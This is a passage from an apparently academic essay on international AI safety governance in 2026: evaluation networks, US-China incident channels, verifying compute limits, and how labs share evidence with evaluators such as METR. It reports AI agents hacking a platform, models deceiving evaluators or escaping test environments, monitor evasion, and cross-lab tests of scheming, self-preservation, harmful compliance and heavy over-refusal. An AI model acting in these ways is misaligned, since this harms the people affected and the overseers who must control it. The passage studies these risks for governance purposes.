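| **Main work** | AI-generated content, model tests, risk assessment | Guidance on automated tests, with agents to follow |
| **American contribution** | Jointly led the first test | Hosted the San Diego talks and wrote the draft behind the guide |

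The network's methods largely survived. After the 2024 exercise, the three institutes concluded that small differences in settings could change a score, and that evaluators should document their choices and might register their plans in advance. The 2026 guide repeats all three points. It also recommends the two testing tools the institutes used in 2024, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

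The shared purpose survived less well. The founders made risk assessment one of the Network's three areas of work, but by 2026 the members could not say whether an evaluation needed a theory of harm. They had also tested agents together in 2025, but left them out of the first guide, saying that agents raise additional problems of method. The first guide therefore covers the part of their work that has least to do with what a developer may release, though the members may have left agents out only from caution about a difficult subject.

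Realists could have predicted either that the Network would decay as American interest faded, or that the United States would shape it to serve its own purposes. The second prediction was more accurate. Britain took over as coordinator, but the guide refers evaluators to an American draft, CAISI's NIST AI 800-2, at nearly every stage. The United States contributed little to the second joint test and is not listed as a participant in the third, but it then hosted the meeting on the subject for which it already had a draft ready.

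The neoliberal account predicts that members will keep an arrangement that makes their results comparable even if their leaders care less about safety, and the members did keep it. Britain's larger role also fits Snidal's argument that a few states can take over some of the burden from a retreating leader. However, agreeing on scoring methods is mostly a coordination problem, so nearly any theory would have predicted that the agreement would last.

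Experts inside the institutes seem to have preserved their methods but not entirely the reason for using them, whereas cognitivists would have expected them to preserve both. The American institute did not abandon safety altogether, since it remained concerned with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but its superiors set the wider aims.

### Expertise, American interest or low cost

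Some direct evidence suggests that expertise kept the work going. British and American staff wrote a joint paper on analysing test logs, which the guide cites, so they were still cooperating after their governments renamed the institutes. The lessons of 2024 also survived the loss of directors and the new political aims. Haas would expect this of specialists in permanent posts who agree on how to check a result.

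It is much harder to show that the experts sustained any of this work against American wishes, because the administration had a use for common testing methods, especially ones based on its own draft. When NIST announced the February consensus, it presented CAISI's part in the Network as following both the commerce secretary's instructions and the government's AI plan. The evidence for persistence would be much stronger if the United States had objected to the guide and the other members had published it anyway.

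The United States also has power over the other members beyond drafting. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The Americans dropped the requirement within weeks after British lobbying, and AISI is now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, conceded that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Britain could still lose access to the models it needs to test, even if it outspends the American centre.

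The agreement required little of its members, which explains why they reached it at least as much as their expertise does. Translating thousands of prompts and employing skilled staff takes money, but no member had to delay a model, overrule a company or accept another country's verdict on its own products.

The Network's members agreed on how to run automated tests, but this did not settle whether governments should require companies to take them. Two months later, in September 2026, members split over an appeal for mandatory testing before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that Australia, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission signed it. The United States, Britain, France and Japan, which also belonged to the Network, did not.

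American interest and the light demands of membership are therefore enough to explain why the Network survived. Expertise better explains what its members wrote, and it probably made their agreement quicker and more useful. The case modestly supports Haas's claim about measurement standards but provides almost no evidence about limits.

Even a clearer success for the network would have been a success among friendly countries. China is not a member, and Lee and Hedlin note that it has no single specialised institute like CAISI. Several Chinese agencies share AI oversight, and many of the most experienced technical people work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models. Inviting China would also mean deciding who should represent it. An invitation is unlikely anyway, because under the American mandate "adversary" systems are something to assess, not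 the work of possible partners.

### From August to December 2026

There is little public record of the Network's work after its July meeting in Seoul, where members said they would next align on practices for testing agents. In October, two members, Britain and Canada, renewed a separate partnership under which they will develop compatible AI security standards and explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. The partnership keeps their expertise in use but could make the wider Network less important.

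The Network next appears in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November. They promised a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and managing their risks, and named the Network among the bodies that could make methods and results more comparable. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

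Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed the declaration, making up four of the Network's ten members. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the companies that signed, but Google was not. Because the United States did not sign, the declaration could become a better test of persistence than the July guide. If the four governments build the repository and keep publishing comparable results, including results that embarrass their own companies, they will sustain a standard that the United States has not endorsed. They will still depend on American companies for most of the models.

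## The United States and China: shared risks, rival aims and the problem of checking

The Network's experts had an easier job than anyone who wants the United States and China to accept the same standard, because the Network's members are mostly on good terms. A limit on the most capable models would need both countries to accept it, and each wants to lead in AI. By early December 2026, their governments had agreed to talk about AI risks, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not agreed on how developers should test a model or when they should stop.

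### What each side is afraid of

The Chinese government recognises several of the dangers that most worry Western safety researchers. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers AI that improves itself, deceives its evaluators or escapes from a test environment. These risks overlap with the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024. The framework suggests that Chinese officials take the risks seriously, but because it is guidance, not law, it is much weaker evidence that a Chinese company would have to delay a profitable model over them.

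American officials talk more about misuse. Their testing centre concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump calling superintelligence "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". The two governments' concerns also overlap most clearly on misuse. When Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that they would hold talks, SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs. Both governments can easily acknowledge this risk because neither has to admit that its own companies might be the danger.

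That became harder to avoid in July 2026, when an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cites the attack as a reason for the United States and China to talk, and argues that they are starting to converge on safety. Part of its evidence is that the heads of AI labs in both countries now speak more openly about the risks. Lab heads may influence their governments, but they don't make policy.

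American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In 2017 China overtook Britain as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner in AI safety, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. These contacts give the experts some of the cohesion that Cross considers important, but writing a paper together does not commit anyone to a policy.

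Each country also fears the other's success. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay that called for a slowdown on safety grounds and warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing says it takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. An expert who persuades a government that AI is dangerous can therefore also give it another reason to stay ahead.

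On 8 September the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. Distillation means training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless. The US Treasury has also imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry says these have no factual basis, according to *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

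The dispute affects safety standards because testing a model can look much like copying it. An evaluator sends a model thousands of hard questions and records the answers, and so does a company that wants to distil it. American labs therefore have a reason to turn away Chinese testers, even honest ones.

### What the two governments have agreed

An earlier attempt, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Biden administration brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The American experts therefore had no technical counterparts to persuade. Later that year, however, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

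Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue at their May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs Chinese economic policy, discussed AI in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.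 That round of consultations also covered tariffs and investment.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced on 26 September that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

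On 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could be a first step towards a measurement standard that includes China. Bessent also warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

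A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. The two governments also need to agree on what counts as an incident. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and engineers stop it within an hour, its developer might call this a successful test, while the other government might call it an emergency.

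Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. VOA notes that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to always keep AI under human control, a broader appeal that doesn't mention the military.

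Even Bessent's version would allow an officer to approve a machine's list of targets within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The understanding might still become a norm, but for now it would be hard to catch either army breaking it.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. By early December there was no clear public confirmation that the two sides had met or postponed the meeting. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, argues that the talks should next cover what developers have to do before they release a system. This would move the talks from warnings about accidents to process standards.

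### Rival places to write the rules

Both governments say they want to manage AI risks, but they disagree about where countries should write global rules. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough, said the UN should be the main channel. The Trump administration, by contrast, voted against the UN's scientific panel. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

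Krasner would see a contest over who gets to move first. With its own organisation, China could gain the advantages the United States has had in the Network. A country that wanted good relations with both might then have to test a model twice.

Experts could reduce this problem without settling the political dispute, because two organisations can adopt the same test. The bilateral dialogue also has an advantage because it belongs to neither side. But its agreements bind only the two powers, and other governments may resent rules they had no part in writing.

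### Experts, accidents or bargaining

Trump and Xi decided in May to talk, two months before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted the dialogue. It may help explain why incidents were prominent in September. Haas expects governments to seek advice after a shock, but here the leaders had chosen the subject before the attack.

Bargaining clearly shaped the setting. Economic officials led the talks alongside tariff negotiations, and leaders preparing for a summit need something to announce. An incident channel suits this purpose because it requires few concessions and restricts no company. However, Washington doesn't seem to have traded chips for Chinese cooperation. It tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and although Beijing objected, Xi still met Trump.

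The Carnegie Endowment urged the United States to reject any "chips for safety" deal that eased export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. One problem with such a deal is that China would have the chips for years but could drop its safety commitments at any time, perhaps without the United States noticing.

The experts' contribution is harder to identify. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapts the format of the two countries' military talks on encounters at sea. The proposed dialogue would include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, and would review each incident afterward. The governments' channel has a similar purpose, but that doesn't show that anyone at the Treasury followed the experts' advice.

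The incident channel may not have needed much persuasion. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it does not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities. Neither government wants to mistake the other's accident for an attack, so in neoliberal terms the channel is close to an assurance problem, the type that Zürn expected states to solve most easily.

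Suppose that AI agents from a Chinese lab break into the network of an American power company. Washington may have only hours to decide whether Beijing ordered the attack. A quick denial from Beijing could prevent retaliation, but a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. Technical experts could help by agreeing beforehand which records would show that an agent had acted on its own and how the other side could check them.

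Earlier crisis lines between the two countries have been unreliable. When American aircraft hit China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, Washington could not get through to officials in Beijing. The new plan also leaves out private companies, as the Singapore-based researcher Manoj Harjani told Lim and Kok. This is a serious gap, because a lab will often know about an incident before its government does.

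Summit diplomacy therefore probably explains why the two governments agreed when they did, though expertise may explain some of what they chose to discuss. That influence is more limited than Haas's theory requires, because nothing suggests that either government has changed its mind about what it wants from AI.

### What rivals can safely work on together

Governments that want to cooperate still have to decide what to tell each other. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of working with a rival on technical AI safety:

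- The work could make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on human feedback, for example, makes them safer but also more useful.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could reveal secrets about something other than AI. To estimate what an AI hacker could do to a power grid, researchers need to know the grid's weaknesses.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

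They then consider how these risks apply to four areas of research. They use "protocols" to mean written procedures, such as a lab's safety framework or a standard for reporting incidents. "Infrastructure" means shared computers and software.

| | More capable AI everywhere | Rival catches up | Secrets leak | Rival does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification methods** | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if they check only what both sides already know | Possible, since inspectors may see hardware and security systems | A hidden backdoor could let a state fake compliance |
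| **Protocols** | Unlikely | Minimal risk | Little risk outside security topics | Little direct risk, but states may bend the rules in their favour |
| **Infrastructure** | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Depends on how far it builds on national systems | Serious risk of misuse or tampering |
| **Evaluations** | Unlikely, except indirectly | Possible if experts share ways of drawing out abilities | High for hacking tests, low for tests of bias | Low for shared questions, higher for joint tests |

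Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification methods and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Evaluations, the Network's main subject, are therefore among the harder areas to share with China. Evaluators need techniques that bring out a model's full ability, and the same techniques can improve the model. When researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, developers built the idea into their products. American evaluators who taught Chinese colleagues a new technique like this could be helping Chinese labs.

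The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and some of the researchers work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings and so has an interest in finding that cooperation is possible. Bucknall and colleagues accept that protocols can become politicised. States and companies often use international standards to advance their own interests, though the researchers regard Chinese misuse of the process as more the exception than the rule.

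Bucknall and colleagues draw on Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety technology, *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both sides could see they would benefit, because an unauthorised explosion might start a war. The early devices were also simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing anything sensitive about their weapons.

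The United States did not give Pakistan the same kind of technology in the early 2000s, although Pakistan was a partner and the Soviet Union had been America's main enemy. American law restricted what could be shared, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American device might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Friendly relations were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing. One state must be able to explain a safety technology without revealing too much, and the other must be able to use it without fearing a trick.

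Some AI safety methods pass this test better than others. A form for reporting incidents is easy to explain and can't hide a backdoor, as a monitoring device inside a chip might. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips, which the company said had none. Any agreement that relied on American chips to monitor Chinese data centres would meet the same suspicion.

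### From a promise to a claim that inspectors can check

Rivals have developed verification methods together before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but American doubts about measuring Soviet tests helped delay ratification. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Relations were also improving quickly, so the experiment doesn't fully explain that outcome, but it gave each government evidence about the methods without relying on the other's word.

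*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores whether the two countries could do something similar for AI. Its American, Chinese and other contributors include Ding and two of Bucknall's co-authors. They start from the need to turn a goal into a concrete claim that somebody can check.

If the United States and China agreed that neither should secretly train a dangerous model, negotiators would have to base the rule on something countable, because inspectors have no instrument that measures danger. They might agree that neither country will use more than 10²⁶ operations on one training run without telling the other. They would then have to define a training run, list the data centres the rule covers and decide what records each centre must keep. Otherwise a lab could split one run across ten sites and report it as ten small runs.

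The size of the limit also determines how often inspectors must visit. Huawei's Horinger site may have computing power equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site would do about 2.8 × 10²⁴ a day and reach the limit in roughly 36 days. Inspectors who came every three months could miss two complete runs. Slow detection can destroy an agreement even when both states want it.

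A claim that is easy to check can also fail to reflect the danger, as this one would with most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Verification therefore can't make up for the experts' failure to agree on a measure.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing before the two countries can settle on practical arrangements.

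Oversight relies mainly on people. Inspectors could visit a data centre, compare its chips with a declared list and question the staff. The United Nations policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds protection for whistleblowers and warns that developers' self-reports do not replace outside checks. Governments could begin with these methods because visits and interviews need little new technology. However, they mainly require access, which is what a rival least wants to give. Whistleblowers would need protection even when their own government was breaking the agreement.

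The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, also notes that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating without special tools. Chips look the same whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

Proof-based methods could fill this gap. A lab can run an agreed program on its private data and show another party the result, with proof that it used the right program and data. As Lawfare explains, the other party sees only the result. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a Tsinghua commentary by Dong, similarly argues for records that reveal any tampering and for safety tests that third parties can repeat, so the idea has supporters on both sides.

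Suppose a lab divides the record of a training run into 10,000 segments and gives the other government a digital fingerprint of each. If the lab later changes a segment, the segment will no longer match its fingerprint. Inspectors then pick 300 segments at random. A computer that both sides trust repeats those calculations and reports only whether the results match the record, so the model and the training data never leave the lab. If the lab has falsified 1% of the segments, the inspectors have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one.

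This is partly available now. Some recent chips, including the H100, offer confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is using it and can show an outsider which program is running. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it usable on a limited scale for calculations that are not very sensitive. The most sensitive calculations, which probably include training a frontier model, would need large investments in data centre security.

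Even a perfect proof covers only the computing that a lab has declared, so inspectors would have no fingerprints to check from a secret data centre. Infrastructure-based methods could help by making chips and data centres easier to monitor. A security feature in each chip, or a separate device attached to it, could record how much work the chip does. An inspector could then compare the total with what the country had declared, and look for chips that had stopped reporting.

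The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over each other's territory to take pictures, suggests a way to limit what such devices reveal. Members could use only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. Similarly, a device on a chip could report the amount of computing and nothing about the model. Bucknall and colleagues note that devices that work with any chip could avoid exposing some hardware details. But many of these devices don't exist yet, and few have faced a determined attempt by a state to fool them.

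### Is verification hopeless?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objects that nobody can verify compliance with an agreement of this kind. If that is right, a promise from Beijing is worth little, and an American company that keeps to a limit may be giving up its lead. China could raise the same objection about the United States, which has far more computing power to hide.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study, reaches the more hopeful conclusion that many possible agreements appear verifiable without speculative technology. Physical access can often replace devices that engineers have yet to build. If inspectors can enter a data centre and seal its network cables, they rely less on data from its chips.

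The two positions conflict less if verification doesn't have to be certain. Sacks is right that no method would catch every violation, but an agreement only has to make cheating not worth the risk. In Gan's example of a pause, a chance of about one in three of catching a secret advance in time is enough. The chance would have to be higher for a state that gained more from cheating.

The answer also depends on what the agreement limits. Frontier training needs many chips and a great deal of electricity, so a large site would be hard to hide completely. Satellite images can help find such a site, but they are far too imprecise to count its chips. Cottier and Bye's highest estimate for Horinger was almost four times their lowest. If Huawei makes 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a 5% error in the count would leave 75,000 unaccounted for.

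Sacks's objection is strongest against limits on things that leave little physical trace. A better training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads and computer files, and it could let a lab reach a dangerous ability with far fewer chips. Inspectors could watch every large data centre and still miss it. As methods improve, a limit on computing power would have to fall to cover smaller sites, which would make it harder to check.

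Experts from the two countries could therefore probably do most for a limit by working on verification. If American and Chinese engineers design the verification devices together and publish the designs, neither government has to trust a machine that only the other understands, and outsiders can look for backdoors. The work would take years, and the equipment might never be used. Neither government's public account of the 2026 talks mentions letting the other's inspectors into a data centre.

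## Company secrecy and cooperation between frontier labs and outside evaluators

Most American experts can't see inside a frontier lab, and Chinese inspectors are unlikely to enter an American data centre soon. This is a problem for an epistemic community, whose members need to check each other's claims. The British researchers who found the loss of ozone over Antarctica could measure it without permission from DuPont, which made CFCs. In AI, a few competing companies own nearly all of the most useful evidence, including training records, unreleased models and logs of what AI agents have done inside a company. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but by then its developer may have been using a stronger one for months.

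### Why labs keep evidence private

The simplest reason labs withhold information from outside evaluators is to protect trade secrets. A lab that explains how it trained a model gives its rivals work they would otherwise have to pay for. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions information about computing power and training as examples. Such secrets lose value as rivals catch up, so a lab could publish many of them after a year or two, but that is too late for a standard that has to cover this year's models.

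Labs also keep some evidence secret for security, because it would help criminals as much as competitors. A description of how testers got past a model's safeguards would also show others how to do it. Sharing it with evaluators in confidence is safer than publishing it, but gives thieves another place to steal it from. According to METR's *Updates*, in 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but evaluators will become more attractive targets as labs share more with them.

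Labs also have legal reasons to be wary of outside evaluators. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might punish labs that break their public safety promises. This gives labs a reason to keep the promises, but an auditor's critical report could also become evidence against the lab that commissioned it. In aviation, a partial remedy is that American pilots can usually avoid a penalty if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA.

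The last reason is specific to dangerous technologies, where a finding about risk may help others build the risky technology. Anthropic defends its redactions in METR's November 2026 report partly on this ground. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

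Many safety researchers would make this argument themselves, so they can't easily dismiss it. It also suits the company, because the same facts are commercially valuable, and an outsider can't tell whether safety or commercial interest decided the matter. To find out, outsiders could ask the lab to show the evidence to a few trusted experts who don't work for any AI company. A lab worried only about speeding up its rivals would have little reason to refuse.

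### What labs have shared with each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each used the other's public API, and each relaxed some external filters that would have blocked the tests. They exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August. The table combines results from Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues' *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) and OpenAI (2025).

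| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| **Subjects** | Help with misuse, flattery, self-preservation, undermining oversight | Conflicting instructions, attempts to break safeguards, false statements, scheming |
| **Good results** | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better | Claude was the best at keeping to its instructions when a user contradicted them |
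| **Poor results** | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests | Claude resisted attempts to break its safeguards less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy |

Anthropic's main tool was an AI agent, a version of Claude, which held thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models. In some, it played a user planning an attack on a sports event or a dam. Another Claude model scored the transcripts, usually without being told which company's model had produced them. It could still favour the style of other Claude models. But each company published a result favourable to the other, in OpenAI's case on conflicting instructions, which makes it less likely that either was using the exercise as advertising.

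The exercise hardly tested whether labs would share secrets. It covered only models already on the market, and Anthropic's researchers had to leave out tests that relied on a model's private reasoning text. A well-funded outsider could have run much the same tests, except with the filters relaxed. Both companies warned against exact comparisons, since each knew its own models better. OpenAI concluded that common testing tools and standards would make such exercises easier, and said the American and British government institutes could help.

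Labs also have a permanent channel for private exchanges in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts at misuse, and new abilities that cause concern. Sharing flaws is in everyone's interest, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. New abilities are harder to share, since a warning that a model can now do something dangerous also tells rivals that it is possible. Outsiders see little of what the members share, so the forum can make the labs safer without giving other experts anything to check.

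### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest test of whether an outside evaluator can work with secret evidence. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and whether the company's use of AI in its own research was the cause. Its researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

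Anthropic showed METR a great deal of internal material. According to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained them, figures on computing power and staff, and the company's spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though some sensitive topics were off limits. In a few cases Anthropic judged relevant information too sensitive to show even to METR.

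METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI assistance accounted for around 80% of it, though Infobae notes that this estimate is also very uncertain. METR saw nothing that would clearly prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more data.

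METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. It therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which shows readers roughly where evidence is missing but not what that evidence was.

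Secrecy did less damage in an earlier exercise. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it points out, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. These are only two cases, but they suggest that labs guard evidence about the speed and causes of their progress more closely than evidence about their safeguards. That is a problem for anyone designing a limit, who needs to know how quickly a lab could reach it.

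### Can other experts accept a result they cannot inspect?

thezvi reports that METR's result led many people to expect faster progress, and that the unreleased models made the difference. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. The data that undermined this argument came from systems that outsiders could not run.

METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. METR has also found ways around the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. It depends on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.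 In August it announced about $71 million in new donor commitments.

METR's access also let it catch a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports that nobody outside could have noticed. The public report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that gave a less certain estimate. Its central figure was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

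There is a case for caution because METR depends on the labs for more than documents. METR says AI companies have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations and research. An evaluator would struggle to work without this access, which could make it gentler without anyone asking. Anthropic also controlled much of what METR saw. We can't judge the findings by whom they helped, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress might have attracted investors as much as it worried regulators.

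A simple calculation shows how much an evaluator's report should change an outside expert's estimate of a lab's progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expert thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab's progress has doubled. A competent evaluator with full access would report a doubling 90% of the time if it had happened, and 20% of the time if it hadn't. After such a report, the expert should raise the estimate to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%. If a second evaluator reached the same result from separate evidence, the estimate should rise to about 90%. But if the second evaluator read the same files and would have agreed regardless, it should stay at 66%. Giving ten evaluators the same files therefore adds less than it seems to, though it does guard against careless mistakes.

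Labs could also withhold less. After Anthropic reported a survey suggesting that its Mythos model had made employees four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long respondents spent answering it. These are basic questions about any survey, and the answers would hardly help a rival train a model.

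Other experts can therefore reasonably accept a verdict like METR's as provisional. A provisional verdict is enough to support a process standard, because even a rough finding that a lab has understated its progress shows why outsiders should check. It is weaker support for a limit, because a government would need to know whether a number was 1.3 or 3 before it gave anything up. Rivals are also unlikely to trust the same evaluator equally. British officials, who work with METR, may take its word about Anthropic, but officials in Beijing have less reason to.

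### Common terms for evaluators

If nobody outside can examine the evidence, knowing how an assessment was carried out becomes more important. For this purpose, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators that includes METR, has written AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access to the system, and freedom to publish. Experts can write this kind of standard even when they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

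Common terms also strengthen evaluators in negotiations. If only some evaluators insist on disclosing redactions, a lab can choose one that doesn't, but it has less choice if all serious evaluators insist on it. Anthropic has adopted similar principles, saying that evaluators should be expert and independent and hold no shares in the company they assess. In October it began to give a METR team access much like an employee's, a first step towards what Dario Amodei has proposed for every frontier lab. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but The Indian Express reports that China's current rules do not give any independent evaluator a continuing place inside a lab.

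### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

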